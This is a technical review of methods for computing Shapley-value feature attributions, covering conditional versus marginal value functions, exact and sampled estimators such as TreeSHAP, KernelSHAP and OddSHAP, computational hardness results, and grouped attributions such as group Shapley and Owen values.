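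With more than five features, *shapr* by default adds coalitions in batches and estimates how much the Shapley values would vary with a different sample of coalitions. It stops when this variation is small compared with the spread of the attributions. In an example that explains predictions of daily bicycle rentals from seven features, it stopped after 90 of the 128 coalitions. The standard deviations it prints measure only the variation from sampling coalitions. If the analyst assumes the wrong distribution for the absent features, the attributions can converge to wrong values with small standard deviations.

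### Corr-SHAP

El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026) propose a faster version of the Gaussian method in *Corr-SHAP*. It adjusts the estimated covariance matrix to be more reliable in small samples, and fills in absent features with their conditional mean instead of many random draws. It also samples coalitions of highly correlated features less often, multiplying a coalition's chance of selection by exp(−λρ̄), where ρ̄ is the average absolute correlation among its members and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights then correct for the uneven sampling.

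Filling in the conditional mean gives the correct value function for a linear model if the features are normal, but not for models in general. Suppose the model is x2² and, given an obesity score x1 of 1, x2 has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.19. Filling in the mean gives 0.9² = 0.81, but the expected value of x2² is 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. El Hamdi and colleagues offer random draws as an option. They also prove an error bound, but it covers only the error from sampling coalitions, not error in the value function.

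They tested Corr-SHAP with boosted trees on four datasets:

- diabetes, with 768 records and 8 features
- heart disease, with 303 records and 13 features
- simulated data with 1,000 records and 10 features, four of them with correlations of about 0.99
- simulated data with 2,000 records and 15 features, five of them with correlations of 0.85 to 0.90.

The median ratio of Corr-SHAP's attributions to KernelSHAP's was 1.00 on all four. The corresponding ratios to the attributions of Leverage SHAP, another method that samples coalitions and assumes independence, were 0.86, 0.89, 0.54 and 0.72.

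El Hamdi and colleagues conclude that Corr-SHAP is more faithful than both. These ratios can't show that, because they compare Corr-SHAP with methods that estimate marginal attributions, not with the true conditional values. In the 10-feature simulation, Corr-SHAP divided the credit among the four correlated features, although only the first determined the outcome. Conditional attributions should divide credit this way, but that doesn't show that the amounts are right. El Hamdi and colleagues simulated the data themselves, so they could have computed the true values, but they report no such comparison.

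### Accuracy with up to 250 features

None of these studies checked accuracy against known values with more than 250 features. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* simulated skewed features with moderate dependence and explained the predictions of a random forest. The study used every coalition with 5 and 10 features, and a sample of 1,000 coalitions with 25, 50, 100 and 250. In the larger cases, it also tried a second autoencoder, trained only on the sampled coalitions. The table shows the mean absolute error of the attributions.

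| Features | Training records | Marginal | Nearby observations | Gaussian | Copula | Autoencoder, all coalitions | Autoencoder, sampled coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.022 | – |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.248 | 0.236 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.101 | 0.050 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 0.877 | 1.009 | 0.166 | 0.154 | 0.689 | 0.147 |

Errors can't be compared across rows, because the outcome formula has more terms when there are more features. Within each row, the results fit the earlier argument about scarce neighbours. The method that uses nearby observations did well with 10 features, was barely better than the marginal method with 100, and was worse with 250. The ordinary autoencoder also lost most of its advantage, but training it only on the sampled coalitions restored that advantage. The Gaussian and copula methods remained competitive even though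 they assumed the wrong distribution. With 250 features and only 10,000 records, the copula method was the most accurate, with an error of 0.147 compared with 0.184 for the autoencoder trained only on sampled coalitions.

For 25 or more features, the study computed the "true" attributions from the same 1,000 coalitions as the estimates. The errors therefore show how well each method fills in absent features, but exclude the error from using only a tiny fraction of the possible coalitions. In these studies, only the simulations with 10 or fewer features compared estimates with Shapley values computed from every coalition.

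The larger simulations also had many more records than features. With 250 features, they had at least 40 records per feature, whereas Van de Wiel and colleagues' cancer study had fewer than two patients per gene.

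## Why are high-dimensional models other than trees hard to explain?

The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition of features. Each feature is either known or absent, so M features form 2^M coalitions, which is about a billion for 30 features and about 10^30 for 100. A computer that evaluated a million coalitions per second would take 18 minutes for 30 features and about 40 quadrillion years for 100. Marginal attributions have this problem too, even though they need no conditional distribution.

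Analysts can use the structure of decision trees and many tree ensembles to compute exact marginal attributions without enumerating coalitions. For most other models, including neural networks, they evaluate a small sample of coalitions and estimate the attributions from it.

### How TreeSHAP avoids the count

Each leaf of a decision tree lies at the end of a series of tests, such as whether age is above 60. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so by linearity an analyst can explain each tree separately and add up the attributions. In the marginal version, a feature that a tree never tests gets zero attribution from that tree. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* how much this reduces the computation. If each of 1,000 trees tests 10 of 100 features, an analyst has to evaluate about a million coalitions, or subsets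 of features (1,000 × 2^10), instead of about 10^30.

TreeSHAP avoids even these by working through the leaves. Suppose a leaf with the value 10 is for patients who are over 60, weigh more than 90 kg and have a blood pressure below 140. The patient whose prediction we want to explain passes only the first two tests, and a background record, which supplies the absent values, passes only the third. A record spliced from the two reaches the leaf only if it takes age and weight from the patient and blood pressure from the background record.

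The three features can become known in six orders. Age adds 10 only if it becomes known after weight and before blood pressure, which happens in one order, so its attribution from this leaf is 10/6, or 1.67. Weight's attribution is the same. Blood pressure subtracts 10 if it becomes known last, which happens in two orders, so its attribution is −20/6, or −3.33. The three attributions sum to zero because neither complete record reaches the leaf.

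In general, if only the patient passes the tests on a features and only the background record passes the tests on b others, each feature in the first set gets

leaf value × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

and each feature in the second set gets

−leaf value × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

A feature gets zero if both records pass its tests. If both records fail the tests on the same feature, no spliced record reaches the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing. The algorithm repeats this short calculation for every leaf and background record, so its running time is proportional to the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the number of background records, a product that does not include the total number of features.

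An older version, called path-dependent, needs no background records. When a node tests a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch the patient would take. When a node tests an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it. Its developers meant this to approximate conditional attributions.

### Two trees with the same predictions

Filom and colleagues show that path-dependent attributions can depend on the order of a tree's tests, even when the order has no effect on the predictions. In their example, the model returns 2.03 if x2 is negative. If x2 is positive, it returns 1 when x1 is negative and 2 when x1 is positive. The features are correlated:

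| Share of records | x1 negative | x1 positive |
|---|---|---|
| x2 positive | 27% | 39% |
| x2 negative | 33% | 1% |

One tree tests x2 first and the other tests x1 first, but they compute the same function. For a record with a negative x1 and a positive x2, both predict 1, which is 0.74 below the average prediction. The attributions divide this difference as follows. (The conditional row assumes that only the signs of the features carry information about each other.)

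| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests x2 first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests x1 first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Conditional, either tree | −0.38 | −0.36 |

The path-dependent ranking reverses because the shares at each test reflect only the tests above it. In the tree that tests x2 first, knowing only x2 gives the shares of x1 among records with a positive x2, which is the conditional answer. Knowing only x1 gives the shares of x2 among all records, which is the marginal answer. The other tree swaps these two cases. The path-dependent version therefore mixes the two value functions, and more training data does not prevent this.

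Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that both first tests separate the outcomes about equally well, so a training algorithm could produce either tree. The ranking differs between the two trees for at least 27 per cent of records. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of equivalent trees, in which the same feature gets a positive attribution from one and a negative one from the other.

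Some researchers still prefer this version. Li, Yu and Low (2026) use it in *TreeGrad-Ranker* as a convenient approximation of conditional attributions because the marginal version relies on unrealistic records. They also found that rounding errors can make a fast, theoretically exact algorithm for trees inexact in practice. The errors in Linear TreeShap, which they describe as the most efficient algorithm known, were up to 10^15 times larger than in their own equally fast method.

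### Which models allow fast exact calculation

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the case. The results below rest on the standard but unproven assumption that certain well-studied problems are intractable.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average prediction. By the efficiency property, subtracting all the Shapley values from f(x) leaves the average prediction. To get the Shapley values from average predictions, they compute the average repeatedly, each time making the patient's actual feature values more likely by a different amount. Each result is a weighted sum, with known weights, of the total values of coalitions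 of each size. With enough results, they can solve for these totals, which are all the Shapley formula needs.

The average prediction of a linear regression is easy to compute, since it equals the prediction at the features' averages. For a tree, it is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching that leaf. But logistic regression passes a weighted sum through a curve to produce a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that averaging this probability is intractable even if all combinations of binary features are equally likely. A fast algorithm for computing the average could be used to solve the hard problem of counting the ways to divide a list of whole numbers into two sets with equal sums. The difficulty depends on which output is being explained, since the same model's log-odds are linear and easy to explain.

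When features are dependent, conditional attributions become intractable for much simpler models. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this for data in which one feature determines how all the others are distributed, even when the model only returns that feature's value. Computing exact conditional attributions is also intractable when the distribution is the training data itself, although computing the average prediction then takes only one pass through the records. No version of TreeSHAP can therefore compute these attributions both quickly and exactly.

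In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show that marginal attributions are easier to compute for some models. The table combines their results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues.

| Model | Marginal | Conditional, dependent features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add up their trees' outputs | Fast | Intractable |
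| Tree ensembles that return only the winning class | Intractable | Intractable |
| Logistic regression, explaining the probability | Intractable | Intractable |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Intractable | Intractable |

Some tree ensembles are also hard to explain. Neural networks are intractable to explain even with the simplest value function, which takes every absent value from a single baseline record.

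These are worst-case results, and particular models can be much easier. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) studies neural networks whose values are restricted to two levels. Exact calculation is efficient if both the width of the network and the sparsity of its connections are fixed, but limiting the number of layers is not enough.

### Exact values with 396,065 features

Some models other than trees also have a structure that avoids the count. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses models that multiply one factor per feature. One example is the Cox model, which medical researchers use to predict survival. It calculates a patient's relative hazard, which is the risk of an event such as death at any given moment compared with a baseline, by multiplying the terms exp(β_j x_j).

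Suppose each known feature multiplies the output by u_j and each absent one by 1. Knowing feature i changes a coalition's value by u_i − 1 times the product of the factors already known. Now include every other feature independently with probability t. Its expected factor is 1 − t + t·u_j, and because the inclusions are independent, the expected product is the product of these expected factors. Averaging over all t between 0 and 1 gives each coalition its Shapley weight, so

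φ_i = (u_i − 1) ∫ Π_{j≠i} (1 − t + t·u_j) dt

A single integral replaces the sum over coalitions. With two factors, 2 and 3, the attributions are (2 − 1)(1 + 3)/2 = 2 and (3 − 1)(1 + 2)/2 = 3, which add up to the rise from 1 to 6. The integrand is a polynomial, so evaluating it at M/2 (rounded up) well-chosen points gives the exact integral. Far fewer points are often enough, and Mohammadi and colleagues derive an error bound that users can apply to choose the number in advance. They obtain marginal attributions by replacing the factor 1 for an absent feature with the factor from a background record, then averaging over the records.

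Researchers explained a Cox model trained on 383 patients with a type of brain tumour, using 396,065 measurements of chemical marks on their DNA. With 30 background patients, the exact calculation took about five minutes per patient on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of one millionth reduced the number of points from 198,033 to around 50 and the time to 0.36 seconds. Explaining the logarithm of a Cox model's hazard doesn't require this method, because the logarithm is linear. But the method also covers models without this shortcut, such as kernel regressions that compare a record with every training record.

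### Bounds for neural networks

Ordinary neural networks have no product structure. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts methods for proving that a network's output stays within certain limits. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, divides the coalitions into branches, such as those that contain age and those that don't. For each branch, it computes a lower and an upper limit on the value of every coalition, and combines them into limits on the Shapley values. It then keeps splitting the branches with the widest limits. If the network is linear throughout a branch, the limits coincide and the algorithm doesn't need to examine its coalitions individually.

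Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on networks trained on tabular data, using 100 background records and a time limit of ten minutes. Listing every coalition worked for up to 20 features; beyond that, the graphics processor ran out of memory. VeriSHAP computed exact marginal values for up to 25 features. For a dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to determine each value to within 10 per cent of the network's output, but it did not reach 1 per cent. A margin of 10 per cent can be enough to identify a dominant feature, but not to rank several small ones. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, VeriSHAP found no useful limits on the values.

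The difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of features. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, VeriSHAP computed exact Shapley values for 64 patches of an image in 34 seconds, with absent patches set to zero. Many coalitions of patches had the same value, so the algorithm could treat them together.

### KernelSHAP's regression on sampled coalitions

Most analysts estimate Shapley values instead. KernelSHAP uses the fact that they are the coefficients of a particular linear regression. Its data points are coalitions, its inputs indicate which features each coalition contains, and its target is v(S). It chooses the coefficients φ to minimise

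Σ w(s) [ v(S) − φ_0 − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i ]²

where the outer sum runs over the coalitions and s is the number of features in S. The weight is

w(s) = 1 / [ s (M − s) C(M, s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The fitted formula must also match v exactly for the empty and full coalitions. With 10 features, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even when v itself is far from linear. KernelSHAP fits the same regression to a sample.

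Most current versions sample in pairs, adding the complement of every coalition they draw. If one coalition contains only age and weight, its complement contains all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps. They write v as the sum of two parts:

v_odd(S) = ½ [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ]

v_even(S) = ½ [ v(S) + v(complement of S) ]

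The even part has no effect on the Shapley values because it gives a coalition and its complement the same value. When an order of the features is reversed, the features that came before age come after it. The change that age makes to the even part is then the opposite of its change in the original order, so the two cancel. Paired sampling separates the parts, so variation in the even part no longer affects the estimate.

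The simplest even effects are interactions between two features. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. The paper proves that with paired sampling, adding all the two-feature terms doesn't change the estimates. To improve on the linear regression, an estimator has to include interactions among three or more features. But 100 features form 161,700 groups of three, far too many to fit from a few thousand coalitions.

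### Methods that rely on a few interactions

SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, make the problem manageable by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Their developers designed them for large language models, where the features may be the words of a prompt. One can write any value function as a sum of terms

(−1)^(number of features that S shares with T)

with one term for each group T of features and a coefficient for each term. A complete sum has 2^M terms, but if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, a method can recover the rest from a much smaller number of coalitions. ProxySPEX looks for them by fitting boosted trees to the sampled coalitions. These trees predict v(S) from which features are present, so they approximate the value function whatever type of model the analyst is explaining.

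The odd-function estimator, OddSHAP, combines these ideas. It samples coalitions in pairs, uses ProxySPEX to find the largest terms with an odd number of features, and fits only those terms with a regression like KernelSHAP's. It can omit terms with an even number of features because they belong to the even part of v, which doesn't affect the Shapley values.

The table shows mean squared errors from the comparison in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. LeverageSHAP is an improved version of KernelSHAP that doesn't model interactions. The tree proxy takes Shapley values directly from boosted trees like those in ProxySPEX, which corresponds to keeping all of ProxySPEX's interactions.

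| Model and data | Features | Coalitions valued | LeverageSHAP | Tree proxy | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, film reviews | 14 | 1,440 | 0.000077 | 0.00036 | 0.000046 |
| Image model, photographs | 16 | 1,705 | 0.000035 | 0.000046 | 0.000013 |
| Boosted trees, cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 0.000032 | 0.00042 | 0.0000042 |
| Boosted trees, health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 0.00062 | 0.00070 | 0.000058 |
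| Boosted trees, crime | 101 | 11,126 | 0.75 | 5.3 | 0.13 |

Errors can't be compared across rows because the models' outputs have different scales. Within each row, OddSHAP has the smallest error of the three, and its advantage over LeverageSHAP is larger for the tree ensembles than for the two neural networks. Another estimator, RegressionMSR, had slightly smaller errors than OddSHAP on both networks. The tree proxy's errors may not disappear as the sample grows, because boosted trees may be unable to represent the value function exactly. RegressionMSR corrects for this, and OddSHAP reaches the exact values once it has evaluated every coalition.

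All the tests with more than 16 features used tree ensembles or synthetic data, for which TreeSHAP gave the exact answer. This is a serious gap because methods that work on trees can fail on neural networks. One method in the comparison assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. Its error on the cancer trees was 0.00000064, smaller than OddSHAP's, but on the language model it was 0.0016, about 35 times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues found that such interactions are largely negligible in the trees but not in the networks.

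Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP's exact values for a somewhat larger test, on neural networks with more than 20 features. They confirmed that LeverageSHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR, the version of RegressionMSR that uses boosted trees, did well on some datasets and badly on others. Its earlier results on large tree ensembles had not shown this inconsistency.

### Fewer model runs per explanation

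Some users don't need every attribution. A lender may only have to give a rejected applicant the four main reasons. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) stops sampling once the confidence intervals show, within a chosen tolerance, which features have the largest values. A feature clearly among the top four doesn't need a more precise estimate. On common credit datasets, this required about a fifth as many samples on average as estimating all the values precisely.

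Trained explainers instead do most of the computation once, during training, and reuse the result for many explanations. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a neural network to take an input and return all its attributions at once. The training minimises the same weighted error as KernelSHAP's regression, using coalitions sampled across many inputs, so it doesn't require known Shapley values. The trained explainer then runs once per input, with no further runs of the original model. This speed suits a bank that explains thousands of decisions a day, but the explainer can be wrong about an unusual applicant, and the bank can't detect the error from a single run. With KernelSHAP, the bank could draw more coalitions for that applicant until the estimates stabilised.

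### The distribution within each coalition

Better sampling doesn't solve the other difficulty, finding the value of each sampled coalition. The errors in the table above measure only how close an estimator comes to the Shapley values for a given value function v. FastSHAP likewise learns attributions for whichever value function is used in its training.

Sampling reduces the number of conditional distributions to estimate. For the 101 features of the crime data, an analyst could train a separate regression for each of the 11,126 sampled coalitions. This is feasible, since Olsen and colleagues trained even more for the census data. But the average coalition has about 50 known features, and each regression has to estimate how all of these together predict the output from the same limited set of records.

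The two difficulties are easiest to tell apart in the brain tumour data. Because of the Cox model's structure, computing its marginal attributions takes a third of a second. Its conditional attributions would require the distribution of hundreds of thousands of DNA measurements given any subset of the others, and there are only 383 patients to learn it from. TreeSHAP's shortcut doesn't carry over to conditional attributions, because a feature that a tree never tests can still receive conditional credit from that tree. Even a perfectly known distribution would not be enough, since Van den Broeck and colleagues' hardness results already assume one.

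As of late 2026, it is unclear how accurate marginal estimates are for neural networks with hundreds or thousands of features. The estimators can run at that size, but exact values to compare them with are available only for small networks or special cases such as the 64 image patches. The accuracy tests described earlier for conditional attributions stop at 250 features. It is also largely unknown which restrictions on both the model and the feature distribution would make exact conditional values computable. Marzouk and colleagues ruled out one natural candidate, a distribution in which features depend on each other through a chain of hidden states. Under this distribution, marginal attributions are fast to compute for trees and linear regression, but conditional ones remain intractable.

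## What changes when features are explained in groups?

Shapley values depend on which columns an analyst counts as separate features. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature to a dataset. For example, a model might compute f = x_A·x_B, where features A and B are independent and each average zero. For a record in which both equal 1, the prediction is 1, while the average prediction is 0. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at 0, because the other averages zero. Whichever feature becomes known second raises the expected output from 0 to 1, so each receives a Shapley value of ½.

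Now add a column C that is an exact copy of B. The expected output, under the conditional value function, is 1 for every coalition that contains A and at least one of the two copies, and 0 for all others. The three features can become known in six orders:

| Order | Feature that raises the output to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

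A receives 4/6, or 2/3, and B and C receive 1/6 each. The new column adds no information and the predictions do not change, yet A has gained credit, and B and C together have only 1/3, less than B had alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive trait and C is a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model will produce different numbers if only one of them counts C as a feature.

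If k identical columns replace B, A receives k/(k + 1) and each copy receives 1/(k(k + 1)). With nine copies, A receives 0.9 and each copy receives about 0.01.

The effect also occurs when the copy is imperfect. Miroshnikov and colleagues analyse the same product model with a third feature, C, which the model ignores but which is correlated with B. If the expected value of B is 0.9 when C = 1, then in a record where all three features equal 1, B and C together receive ½ − 0.9/6 = 0.35, and A receives 0.65.

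### Dilution

When many features carry the same information, each can look unimportant even though together they matter a great deal. This is called dilution, and it can change how features rank. For example, if ten identical features share a contribution of 1 equally, each receives 0.1, and an unrelated feature with a contribution of 0.2 ranks above each of them.

Basu and Maji (2020), in *Multicollinearity Correction and Combined Feature Effect in Shapley Values*, measured dilution in models that predict house prices from 331 features. They added a near-copy of one feature, retrained the models, and compared the feature's Shapley value for one house before and after. In a random forest, the value went from −211 to −108, and the copy received −102. The value also shrank by about half in the other four types of model. Real correlated features had a smaller effect than the near-copy. The area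 of a house's first floor has a correlation of 0.82 with the area of its basement, and including the basement area reduced the Shapley value of the first-floor area by 29 to 36 per cent.

Basu and Maji treat this reduction as an error and correct it by adjusting the other features to remove their linear correlation with the one under study. In the random forest, this gave the original feature −214 and the copy −210. But the corrected values no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, because each column receives full credit for the same information. Grouping the columns avoids the reduction without counting that information twice.

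### Group Shapley values

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, start with a partition, which assigns every feature to exactly one group. They then apply the Shapley formula with whole groups as the players. For K groups, the value of group G is

φ_G = Σ [ |T|! (K − |T| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(T ∪ G) − v(T) ]

where T runs over every set of groups that does not include G, and |T| is the number of groups in T, not the number of features. All the features in a group become known together. Efficiency, symmetry and the other Shapley properties still hold, but they now apply to groups. In the product example, A receives ½ and the group of B and C receives ½, however many copies the group contains.

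Grouping also makes the calculation much faster. The number of terms in the sum falls from 2^(M − 1) for M features to 2^(K − 1) for K groups, a reduction by a factor of 2^(M − K). With 50 features in 5 groups, this factor is 2^45, or more than 10^13. An analyst who wants conditional values then has to estimate only 30 conditional distributions, one for each coalition of groups except the empty and the full one. However, grouping doesn't reduce the dimension of these distributions, because each still covers all the features in the absent groups.

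Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that marginal and conditional attributions give each group the same value if the groups are independent of each other, so the analyst does not have to choose between the two methods. Each coalition consists of whole groups, so the known features carry no information about the absent ones. Combining whole groups from different records also produces realistic records, so the model does not have to extrapolate. Each group therefore gets the same value in two models that agree on all real data, even if the models use the features within the group differently.

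### Adding up the values of single features

A simpler way to explain a group is to compute a Shapley value for each feature and add them up, as Aas and colleagues did for the mortgage data. Jullum and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as treating the group as one player if two conditions hold:

- The model adds up over the groups, so that f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_K(x_K), where x_k contains only the features in group k.
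- The groups are independent of each other.

Under these conditions, learning one group gives no information about the others and does not change their effect. Each group therefore changes the expected output by the same amount regardless of the order in which the groups become known. A group's value is its part of the model, f_k, minus the average of f_k.

In the product example, the groups are independent, but the model multiplies them instead of adding them. B and C receive 1/2 when they are treated as one player, but their individual values add up to only 1/3.

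*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) explains where such gaps come from. It writes the value function as a sum of terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the players involved. A term for two features from different groups is split in half whether the players are features or groups. But for a term involving A, B and C, B and C together receive 2/3 if all three are separate players, and only 1/2 if B and C are grouped as one player.

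The value function in the example has a term of 1 for A and B, a term of 1 for A and C, and a term of −1 for all three so that the same information isn't counted twice. The separate values of B and C add up to ½ + ½ − 2/3 = 1/3, while their value as a group is ½ + ½ − ½ = ½.

Au and colleagues suggest using the gap to measure how strongly a model combines three or more features across groups. They define their value function by shuffling features or retraining the model. With a conditional value function, the gap can be misleading. The model in the example only multiplies two features, and the three-way term comes entirely from the duplicate.

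Jullum and colleagues simulated ten normally distributed features to see how much the two calculations differ when the conditions fail. They divided the features into three or five groups and explained 100 predictions from each of several models. In a linear model with independent features, adding products of features from different groups made no noticeable difference. Correlation between features produced a gap even without any products. The gap grew as the correlation rose and was generally larger with three groups than with five. When the correlation within groups was fixed at 0.87, a small correlation between groups produced only a small gap.

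For a model with terms such as a·b², where a and b come from different groups, Jullum and colleagues report a large gap between a group's Shapley value and the sum of its features' Shapley values, even when all the features are independent. With independent features, the exact values must be equal because each of these terms involves only two features. The gap may come from estimating each expectation with 1,000 random draws.

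Categorical features are a common case where grouping matters. Many models can't use a feature such as marital status directly, so analysts convert it into columns of zeros and ones, one for each status. They often explain the original feature by adding up the Shapley values of its columns. In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) prove, for a model with one numerical and one categorical feature, that treating the columns as one player gives the value the feature would have had without the conversion. Adding up the columns' values generally does not. In a simulated example, the sum often had the wrong sign. With a random forest trained on four categorical features from census data, the two calculations ranked the features differently for 10 per cent of 5,000 people. For one person, education was important when the values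 of its columns were added up but unimportant when the columns were treated as one player.

### Insurance claims and gene sets

Jullum and colleagues applied group Shapley values to a random forest that predicts whether a car insurance customer will make a claim. They divided its 23 features into personal information, track record and information about the car. The average predicted probability was 27 per cent.

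For a single mother of four, two of whom drive, personal information raised the prediction the most. For a 37-year-old father with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, his track record raised it significantly. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three past claims, personal information lowered the prediction and the other two groups raised it. These explanations are easy to read and plausible, but nobody knows the correct attributions for this model, so the example does not test their accuracy.

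In a second application, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, used the activity of 22,283 genes to distinguish 85 patients with inflammatory bowel disease from 42 healthy people. They grouped the genes into 50 established sets and dropped genes that belonged to none. A lasso trained on 100 of the people kept 45 genes, which came from 23 sets. Because 23 groups form more than eight million coalitions, Jullum and colleagues evaluated a sample of 5,000.

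The model classified the other 27 people perfectly. The P53 pathway was the set that differed most clearly between patients and healthy people. Another set, related to inflammation, differed the most between the two forms of the disease, Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, although the lasso had not been trained to tell them apart. Jullum and colleagues found medical studies that support these differences, but did not search the literature exhaustively.

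The Shapley values may be inaccurate because Jullum and colleagues filled in the values of absent genes using nearby observations among the 100 people, a method that works poorly with many features. The 23 sets contain 4,834 genes. Grouping made the Shapley formula manageable here, but it largely didn't solve the problem of estimating the conditional distributions.

### The Owen value

The Owen value divides credit among groups and then among the features in each group. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes this as two games, first one between the groups and then one within each group for that group's payoff. Both games use the Shapley value.

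The Owen value is also the average contribution of a feature over all orders in which the members of each group become known consecutively. In the product example, this rules out the orders B, A, C and C, A, B, because A comes between the two copies. Four orders remain. A raises the output in two of them, and B and C in one each, so A receives ½ and the copies ¼ each. The Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's value.

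For feature i in a group of s features, the formula is

Ow_i = Σ_R Σ_T [ r! (K − r − 1)! / K! ] × [ t! (s − t − 1)! / s! ] × [ v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) ]

where R runs over sets of other groups, Q contains all the features in those groups, and T runs over sets of other features from i's own group. R contains r groups and T contains t features. The amount of computation grows with 2^(K + s) instead of 2^M. With 50 features in five groups of ten, that is 2^15, or about 33,000, instead of about 10^15.

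Tree ensembles allow even faster calculation. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives exact algorithms for marginal Owen and Shapley values. For an ensemble of 300 trees with 81 features in 11 groups, preparing the tables took 32 seconds for Owen values and 20 seconds for Shapley values. Explaining 100 records then took about 0.03 seconds with either.

The guide *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes the Owen value as more appropriate than the ordinary Shapley value when several features come from the same source of evidence. Analysts can also divide groups into smaller groups and repeat the calculation at each level, as *ShapBPT* (2026) does for regions of an image.

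Within a group, however, the choice between marginal and conditional attributions matters again. If the product model uses only B, the marginal Owen values are ½ for A, ½ for B and 0 for C, while the conditional values are ½ for A and ¼ each for B and C. Both methods give the group of B and C a total of ½, but they divide it differently.

Other rules divide the group's total differently. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe the two-step Shapley value, which gives each feature its Shapley value in the game restricted to its group and then divides the rest of the group's total equally among the members. In the product example, B and C have no value without A, so each receives ¼, even if the value function is marginal and the model does not use C.

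### Grouped permutation importance

Au and colleagues apply the same idea to global importance. They shuffle all the columns of a group together, so that each record receives the group's values from one other record. This preserves the correlations within the group. The importance of group G is

E[ L( f(X̃_G, X_rest), Y ) ] − E[ L( f(X), Y ) ]

where L is the model's loss, Y is the actual outcome, and X̃_G contains the group's values from another record.

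Shuffling a group's features together measures how much worse the model does without the group when it still has all the other features. To measure what the group contributes by itself, Au and colleagues compare the loss when every feature is shuffled with the loss when only the features outside the group are shuffled. They also compute group Shapley values from these contributions, and two measures that involve retraining the model, one without the group and one with only the group.

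They compared the measures on simulated data with three groups of ten features. The features in group 1 are noisy readings of a hidden quantity U. Group 2 is a near-copy of group 1, and group 3 contains noisy readings of an independent quantity V. The outcome is 2U + V plus a little noise. A support vector machine, a flexible type of model, gave these results:

| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
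|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the group | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Keeping only the group unshuffled | 6.04 | 5.90 | 1.76 |
| Group Shapley value | 4.12 | 4.01 | 1.54 |
| Training on the group alone | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |
| Retraining without the group | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |

Groups 1 and 2 dilute each other's importance, just as correlated single features do. If the model had the exact values of U and V as inputs, shuffling U would raise the squared error by 2 × 2² = 8, and shuffling V would raise it by 2. If the model instead takes half of U's effect from each of the first two groups, shuffling one of them raises the error by only 2 × 1² = 2, close to the observed 2.64 and 2.57. Retraining without one of these groups does not raise the error, because the model can use the other instead.

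Groups 1 and 2 are interchangeable, but one of them is necessary, and no single row shows this. To find useful combinations of groups, Au and colleagues start with the best single group and keep adding whichever group helps most. The procedure started with group 1 in 46 of 100 repetitions and with group 2 in the other 54, and it always added group 3 next. Adding the remaining group then gave an improvement above a very low threshold in only 15 repetitions.

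Grouped scores can also be wrong when the groups are independent. In another simulation, three groups affected the outcome through the same formula, but the features were strongly correlated in one group, moderately in another and weakly in the last. On average, permutation importance for a random forest gave the weakly correlated group less than half the score of the strongly correlated one. The forest had learned from single features, and it chose those in the strongly correlated group for its first splits more often, whether or not they affected the outcome. Grouping the features after training could not undo this.

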